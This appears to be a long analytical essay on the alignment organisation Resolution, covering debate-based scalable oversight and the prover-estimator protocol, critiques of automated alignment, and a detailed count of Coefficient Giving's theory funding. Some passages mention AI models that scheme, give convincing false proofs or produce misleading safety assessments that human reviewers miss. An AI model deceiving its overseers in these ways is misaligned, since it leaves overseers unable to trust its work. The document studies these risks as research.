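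Models also give convincing but false proofs, as Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi found in a 2025 test cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). A program such as Lean can catch these by checking proofs written in a formal language and rejecting any in which a step doesn't follow. Irving therefore expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental research, where it is often harder to tell whether a result is right.

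Resolution wants to use proofs and experiments together to screen out false progress. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are right. If a test catches 80% of the wrong ideas and passes all the right ones, 240 survive, and about one in five of those is right. If a second, equally good test makes unrelated errors, 88 ideas survive both, and more than half of those are right, but if it misses the same wrong ideas as the first, all 240 still survive.

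Proofs and experiments probably fail in different ways, which supports the idea. But a proof is about a mathematical model, and Lean can't check whether that model resembles a real AI system. Resolution accepts that its own theories will be "toy" ones and that another experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

The last part of the argument is for a large organisation. Timaeus's theory might show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. AISI's alignment team worked on supervision, which could supply the aim but depends on what models tend to learn. Resolution hopes that partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have few chances to fill these gaps. A large organisation can also spread the cost of the security that companies may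 demand before they let outsiders use their best models.

This part has the least evidence. It rests mainly on the founders' experience of working together, which was good enough that they merged but hasn't yet shown that the combination produces better theory.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help supervise AI on tasks they can't check alone. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, and a person who knows much less than either of them decides who wins. Developers train both AIs to win, so training should make them honest if honesty is the best way to win.

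For example, suppose an AI claims that all 1,024 payments in a batch are legitimate, and its opponent has spotted one forgery. The first AI divides the batch in two and claims that both halves are legitimate. The opponent picks the half with the forgery, and the first AI divides that half again. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single payment, and the judge can settle the claim about the whole batch by inspecting that payment.

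The original theorem generalises this. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with very little computing power can reach the right answer to problems far too complex for the judge to solve alone. The method depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have.

### Arguments nobody can refute

Beth Barnes, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested debate at OpenAI with people in place of the AIs. They argued about physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't studied them. She fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with what researchers call an "obfuscated argument", a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, though neither side knew where. When asked to point out the mistake, the honest debater could say only that there probably was one.

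One clear example is RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored, though quick tests show it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into four ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false but can only guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into four smaller ones. After ten rounds, the honest debater has about a one in a million chance of having guessed right every time, and about 500 rounds remain.

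In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that the judge needs to see only a small part of the argument.

### The prover and the estimator

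*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the mistake.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
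3. The estimator gives a joint forecast for the subclaims. This can include links between them, such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. The debate program draws a set of answers at random from the forecast, works out whether the claim would follow from them, and scores the prover.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge checks the remaining claim directly.

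The prover's score for each round is

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (m − p)

and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

- p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim.
- m is 1 if the claim follows from the randomly drawn answers and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes its place.
- a is 1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right.
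- k is the number of rounds still to come, and ρ is a number above 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first forecast.

Suppose the estimator gives a program a 20% chance of working, but its forecasts for the individual tests imply a 90% chance. A prover that called the 20% too low gains 0.7 on average, before weighting. The estimator therefore has to keep its estimates consistent from round to round, and at the end they have to match what the judge finds.

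The estimator assigns probability 0 to RSA-2048 being prime and probability 1 to exactly one of the four ranges containing a factor. Each range then has a 75% chance of being empty. The prover picks a range and claims that 75% is too low. If the judge could check the range, the prover would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, for an average gain of zero. The dishonest prover also can't gain from a mistake it can't locate.

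### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose a debate starts with k = d. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is "stable", its expected score is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power the estimator has. For every prover, there is also an estimator, needing only moderately more computing power, that limits the prover's average score to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If ρ is 2 and d is 3, the honest prover scores at least 0.0625 on average, while a prover that is right half the time scores at most about 0.031 against such an estimator.

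In a stable argument, small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument is stable with constant ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose ten studies all find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. At least five studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each is wrong 10% of the time, that can happen at most 20% of the time, so ρ is 2. In a ten-step proof, a single wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion. If each step is wrong 10% of the time and the errors never coincide, there is always a wrong step somewhere in the proof, so ρ is 10.

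If an argument isn't stable, an honest prover may lose even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If every claim rests on ten subclaims and there are six levels, an honest debater that guesses under the old rules will find the flaw in about one debate in a million. Under the new rules, if ρ is 2, a useful training signal should appear after roughly 2⁶, or 64, debates. But the theorem's upper limit on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold for every subclaim in a step, which is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. A trained estimator might need much less, but the limit is worst for arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence, and those benefit most from the theorem.

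An earlier version of the paper contained an error in the main result, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, supplied a better definition and joined as authors. Scott Aaronson's grant from Coefficient Giving supports Li, so the "consulting shop" Aaronson wanted seems to have helped at least one project. The authors also jokingly thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. This history bears on the plan to automate such work. A proof checker can evidently catch an expert's mistakes, but people supplied the new definition needed to repair the theorem.

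### From an equilibrium to a trained network

The theorems describe a game, and developers would have to train networks to play it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate "Stackelberg equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first, the estimator makes its best reply, and neither can do noticeably better. For example, the prover is right more than 95% of the time if ρ is 2, d is 3, and each condition on its arguments fails for no more than about one question in 1,600.

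Training may never reach such an equilibrium. Suppose two programs are learning to play rock-paper-scissors, and each keeps switching to whatever beats the other's current choice. The only equilibrium is for both to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, but the programs will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever.

The proof doesn't help with this, because it builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its forecasts, and each correction needs true answers that would take an impossible amount of computing to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure. They have shown that a good estimator of limited size exists, but they leave finding one to ordinary training.

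Resolution says debate is "useless" if training can't reach the safe equilibria, and it hopes learning theory will show which equilibria training does reach. This is the clearest reason for the merger with Timaeus. It is also an ambitious goal for singular learning theory, which has no general theorem about where ordinary training ends up, even for a single network.

Experiments can't yet settle the question either. According to Irving, today's models can argue against each other for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can keep going for hours. The guarantee also assumes that the judge's answers are right, so a mistake that most people would make could still decide the debate.

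### Objections from inside and outside

The most detailed criticism of Irving and Pfau's plan appeared in May 2026, a month before the launch. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving and Pfau themselves, argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them is scheming. The risk comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a superintelligent one. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks removes only the mistakes that the reviewers notice.

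Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose researchers initially give a new model a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming model would be just as likely to produce the results. Taking that possibility into account, the chance of scheming is about 9%, even if every paper reported its results correctly. Automated researchers that share weights and training data would probably make shared assumptions like this more common.

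Debate doesn't obviously solve this. The prover-estimator rules help a little, because the estimator can include links between subclaims in its forecast. But the protocol also needs a fixed rule for deciding whether a claim follows from its subclaims, and nobody has such a rule for the claim "this model isn't scheming".

Resolution cites the paper in its launch announcement and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. It plans to study how automation could fail while trying to make it succeed, and to have models check the work of models from other families. It also expects theory to filter out some of the errors. This only partly answers the paper, because proof checking works best on tasks with a clear standard of success, and Bowkis and colleagues are mostly worried about tasks without one.

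Automating theory also requires research taste, because somebody has to choose which theorems are worth proving. Resolution suggests that the hardest part of mathematics may be finding good definitions, and says models have much less of this judgement than the best researchers. It therefore plans to gather experts, give them many chances to use their taste, and train models on a record of their choices. But the field has few confirmed successes, so nobody can be sure the experts' choices are the right ones.

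Irving answers that alignment may not need very deep mathematics. Few people have tried to find the right definitions, so some may be fairly easy to find. People could concentrate on finding them while machines prove theorems and look for counterexamples. If the field needs decades of theory, he thinks its prospects are poor.

Recruitment is a more immediate problem. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, and acknowledges that it may compete with other new organisations for the few experienced researchers who could help found them. It also doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. Timaeus no longer exists as a separate group, and AISI lost its chief scientist in a year when it was due to open a second round of grants, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition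 to safeguard AI development*. (Irving says he left for family reasons.)

Resolution says it will publish openly by default, share its tools where it can and encourage funders to support smaller groups. The grant includes a small budget for Resolution to give to others. Holness-Tofts is also mentoring people who want to build the field, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page from the AI safety training programme MATS. His projects are mostly about headhunting, prizes and operations, so they won't do much for a young theorist who needs a supervisor.

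Running so many projects in one organisation also exposes them to the same mistakes. Resolution tries to limit this risk by operating as a federation, in which each research director has substantial freedom over topics, hiring and culture, though all of them report to Irving. The field also has other organisations. The Alignment Research Center and Simplex are expanding, and RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims to bring the methods of cryptography to AI safety.

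Resolution's dependence on one funder is a harder objection to answer. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to attract others once it has results. It expects some of the new money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year in funding that depends on two stock-market listings.

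This is in tension with one of Resolution's reasons for staying outside the AI companies, which was "We might need to yell". Irving has since said that yelling shouldn't be a last resort, and that Resolution should publish obstacles as it finds them and celebrate them as much as successes. Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, welcomed this independence in *Import AI 461*. But an organisation that wants the companies' best models, and may later want money from their shareholders, has reasons to stay quiet.

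### Has the funder changed its mind about theory?

In 2025 the funder told applicants to answer questions with experiments where they could, and to keep theory close to real networks. It mentions neither rule in its published explanation of the Resolution grant. Coefficient Giving says only that it wanted to "bet big from the start" where it had "high conviction", and that the money supports a new organisation "scaling rigorous alignment research". Its other reasons apply to its AI grants in general. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donations.

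So any answer about theory is an inference. Much of the plan fits the 2025 rules, because Resolution wants to answer questions about superintelligent AI that experiments alone can't settle, and it intends to test its ideas on real networks as it goes.

Other parts of Resolution's plan would have had more trouble under the 2025 call. Resolution plans to prove asymptotic safety guarantees under assumptions that may not strictly hold for real networks, and hopes to bring training closer to those assumptions. This is reasonable, but it reverses the order the funder wanted. Irving also lists agent foundations and philosophy among the first research areas, and the call set a high bar for such conceptual work.

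The biggest change may be who applies the rules. In 2025 the funder's staff judged theoretical projects one at a time. Now Irving and his research directors will decide which theories are relevant to deep learning, and they can give some of the money to outsiders. This partly gets round the funder's shortage of people who can judge mathematics, but it makes the choice of Irving matter much more than the choice of any single theory. Coefficient Giving names the grantmakers behind its recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, two other AI safety organisations, but not the ones who recommended this grant. The only conditions that Resolution has described apply to the last $52 million, and they concern hiring and computing needs rather than whether the theory works.

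## Theory's share of the money

Coefficient Giving publishes no figure for theory, so estimating one requires going through its grants and deciding which to count. Theory's share also depends on the total used. The known theory grants of 2025 come to about 2% of one reasonable total and 1% of another. The Resolution grant could raise the 2026 share to as much as 16%.

### The counting rule

The public grants database can be downloaded as a spreadsheet that lists each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, according to DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) found only three grants in the downloaded file with the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", while the website showed 107. He relied on the website, and anyone who repeats the count should check both. Good Ventures has a second database, but it can list a smaller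 amount when another donor paid part of a grant, as with MIRI in 2020.

Each grant then goes into one of three groups.

- **Core theory:** the grantee's main output at the time is theory, in the sense defined at the start.
- **Mixed work:** theory is one of the main things the money pays for, but nobody has published how much of it goes to theory.
- **Empirical and other work:** everything else, including benchmarks, experiments on models, training programmes and policy. A grant also goes here if its description is too vague to show any theory.

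General support goes in the group that fits the organisation's main work, and the whole sum counts in the year of the award. This gives the following count for Open Philanthropy and its successor:

| Year | Core theory | Mixed work | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | None found | MIRI |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | None found | MIRI |
| 2018 | None found | None found | |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | None found | MIRI |
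| 2020 | $7,703,750 | None found | MIRI |
| 2021 | None found | None found | |
| 2022 | None found | $1,515,000 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| 2023 | None found | $350,000 | Tom Goldstein |
| 2024 | None found | None found | |
| 2025 | $3,207,000 | None found | Timaeus, Scott Aaronson |
| 2026 so far | None found | $170,000,000 | Resolution, Jacob Tsimerman's institute |
| Year uncertain | $455,000 | $1,020,000 | Four university grants |

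Excluding the 2026 row, the table totals about $21 million, and the Resolution grant alone is seven and a half times that amount.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143, about $1.2 million more than Open Philanthropy's listed grants to MIRI, including the one for retraining programmers. MIRI's figure includes matching funds that donations attracted, which may explain the gap. Even if the whole difference was for theory, it would raise the total for 2016–2020 by only 8%.

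### The close calls

| Grant | Sum | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, general support | $14.6 million | Core | Its main output was mathematical, though the money could also pay for other work |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2021) | About $11 million | Other | Theory is only one part of a broad research programme |
| The 2021 call for proposals | $16.6 million | Other | Applicants had to work with deep learning systems |
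| ARC, general support | $1,515,000 | Mixed | ARC did both theory and evaluations |
| Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal | $1 million | Other | Verification of ordinary software |
| University of Texas, a second grant | $885,000 | Other | No stated purpose beyond AI safety research |
| University of Illinois | $615,000 | Other | Cryptography for auditing AI |
| Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri, Stanford | $153,820 | Other | No stated purpose beyond alignment research |
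| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Mixed | It brings in mathematicians, who may or may not do theory |

Open Philanthropy's published list of grants includes the Texas and Illinois grants. The Illinois grant is for "zero-knowledge proofs", which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Someone sorting grants by title might mistake it for theory about AI systems. The classification of the Berkeley grant is the most open to dispute, and changing it would mean reclassifying the funder's other grants to that centre.

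Theory's share of the 2022 grants depends heavily on how one entry is classified. The database had 47 entries for that year under the AI focus area, worth a total of $72.3 million, and ARC's two grants made up 2.1% of this. The whole 2021 call appeared as a single entry, then worth $14.5 million. Counting that entry as mixed work would raise theory's share to 22%, although only a few of the recipients were known for mathematical work.

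### A share of what?

The narrowest useful total counts only the technical AI safety team's own grants. Jake Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for applicants to its training programme, later put the 2025 figure at over $150 million. Coefficient Giving also reports a wider total that includes security and field-building (training and recruiting people).

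| Total | 2024 | 2025 | The two 2025 theory grants as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | About $40 million | Over $140 million | 2.3% |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | 0.9% |

The narrow total is better for comparing theory with other kinds of research, because a grant for a training course or for protecting a company's computers doesn't fund an alternative way to study alignment. But the funder has published a 2026 forecast only for the wide total, so any comparison between 2025 and 2026 has to use that one. Dividing the 2025 grants by the narrow total and the 2026 grants by the wide one would make theory's recent growth look less than half as large as it was.

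### Missing and misplaced money

The $3.2 million for 2025 is a minimum, and the true total is probably much higher. One of Mendel's colleagues, writing about his effect on theory and interpretability, said Mendel had funded "dozens of projects by capable researchers", but few of these are easy to identify from public sources.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an independent survey of the field's donors, puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000. If, hypothetically, 20 of the unidentified projects were theory and each received that much, theory's 2025 total would rise to about $8.3 million, which is 6% of the narrow total and 2.4% of the wide one. The $2 million grant to Timaeus that Manifund reported, if it exists, would alone raise theory's share of the narrow total from 2.3% to 3.7%.

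Some grants are missing from the database because the funder hasn't listed them yet. In late 2024 one of its grantmakers said that several approved grants weren't on the website. Others may never appear. The funder has said that even a grant's date, amount and recipient can be sensitive, for example if they would reveal its tactics on a contested issue. Policy grants seem much more likely to be sensitive in this way than mathematics grants. If so, the database understates total spending proportionally more than it understates theory spending, and an estimate of theory's share based only on the database will be too high.

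The focus areas are unreliable too. Open Philanthropy filed its support for ARENA, a programme that trains people for engineering jobs in alignment, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and the second Texas grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a search limited to the AI focus area would miss both. It also changes old entries, as it did with ARENA's in May 2025, so two people who apply the same rule to copies of the database downloaded at different times can get different totals.

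Multi-year grants distort the yearly figures. The count puts all of MIRI's $7.7 million in 2020 and none in 2021, though the money was for two years. Splitting it evenly would put about $3.9 million in each year and move the drop in theory funding from 2021 to 2022. The *Overview* says Open Philanthropy's totals vary so much from year to year because of such grants.

Regranting is harder to correct for. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. That fund has supported Vanessa Kosoy and Timaeus, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached theorists without appearing in the count. The *Overview* removes transfers between the two funders because adding their totals would count the same dollars twice. Resolution's regranting can cause the opposite error, where money is counted as theory but goes to other work.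 According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its regranting budget will pay for outside alignment research and infrastructure shared by the research community, and some of that won't be theory.

### What other people counted

In late 2024 a forum user spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's technical grants, mostly by their names. The result, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, found $28 million in grants for the year so far. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do, made up 68% of this. That left about $9 million for everything else, including theory, interpretability, robustness, forecasting and field-building.

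The funder's own account supports the evaluations share. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says the technical team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, about 62% of the $40 million figure Mendel gave for the full year. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* also supports it, since four of the ten grants it lists for July to October 2024 were for benchmarks and none was clearly for theory.

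The *Brief analysis* also found that technical grants other than evaluations had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. Using the funder's later figures, $40 million less $25 million for benchmarks leaves about $15 million, a drop of 76%. The 2022 figure was unusually high because it included all the money from the 2021 call.

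Even allowing for this, other technical work clearly shrank too. Benchmarks displaced nearly every other kind of technical work in 2024, so the absence of theory grants that year is poor evidence that the funder had turned against theory in particular. The writer complained more broadly that very little money went directly towards making AI systems safe. A grantmaker replied that evaluations can persuade people to adopt safeguards, and that the 2024 figure was too low to compare with earlier years.

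Grilo fitted a straight line to Open Philanthropy's yearly AI spending from 2015 to 2021, without separating out theory. The line gives an average of about $31 million a year, or $216 million over the seven years, in 2020 dollars. MIRI's $14.6 million is roughly 7% of that total.

MIRI's share is smaller when measured against later totals. The *Overview* estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, and its own 2025 page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports more than 320 grants worth over $450 million. MIRI's money is about 4% of the first figure and 3% of the second. The amount MIRI received had not fallen, but Open Philanthropy had kept spending elsewhere.

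Grilo's line also predicted $105 million of AI grants in 2025. The technical team alone gave at least a third more than that, even though his sample also included policy grants.

### 2026, with and without Resolution

Coefficient Giving expects its wide total to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The shares below are calculated from a total of exactly $1 billion, so the true shares should be a little lower.

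| What counts as theory | Sum | Share of the 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution and Tsimerman's institute | $170 million | 17% |
| Resolution, in full | $160 million | 16% |
| Resolution, guaranteed money only | $108 million | 11% |
| Half of Resolution's guaranteed money | $54 million | 5% |
| The institute only, with Resolution removed from both sides | $10 million | 1.2% |

The fourth row counts only half of Resolution's money as theory, because Resolution will also run experiments and pay for computing. The half is a guess, since nobody has published how Resolution will divide the money. Even so, theory's share in that row is about six times its share in 2025. Without Resolution, the known share is close to what it was the year before.

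Two other large grants of 2026 went to organisations that mostly do empirical work. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to misbehave, got more than $70 million over two years. Mendel, whose background is in theory, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended that grant. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, got $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder had given it in the previous four years.

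These two grants total at least $138 million, more than Resolution's guaranteed money but less than its full grant. Theory therefore has one recipient funded on the scale of the largest empirical groups, or somewhat above it. Other theory groups receive much less than empirical ones. Epoch's grant averages about $23 million a year, which is more than MIRI's total general support. In 2025 FAR.AI, another mainly empirical group, secured over $30 million from several funders including Coefficient Giving, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That was more than nine times the year's two known theory grants combined.

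### A smaller share, or less money?

A theorist who needs a salary cares about dollars, while the share says more about the funder's priorities. The two have moved quite differently.

| Period | Core theory, per year | Core and mixed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 2021–2024 | None found | $0.5 million |
| 2025 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |

These averages leave out the grants whose year is uncertain, which are too small to change the pattern. From 2021 to 2024, theory received less money and a smaller share of spending than before, though MIRI was still spending its last grant in 2021. In 2025, theory's funding rose slightly above its old average, before adjusting for inflation, but its share remained lower because total spending had grown so much. To match MIRI's 7% share in the early years, theory would have needed about $10 million of the technical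 team's grants in 2025, or $25 million of the wide total. The early totals included policy, so neither comparison is exact, but the known grants fall far short of both amounts.

The same would have happened in 2026 if Resolution had never applied. Tsimerman's institute alone received three times as much as the known theory grants of 2025, but that money would have raised theory's share of the wide total only from 0.9% to 1.2%.
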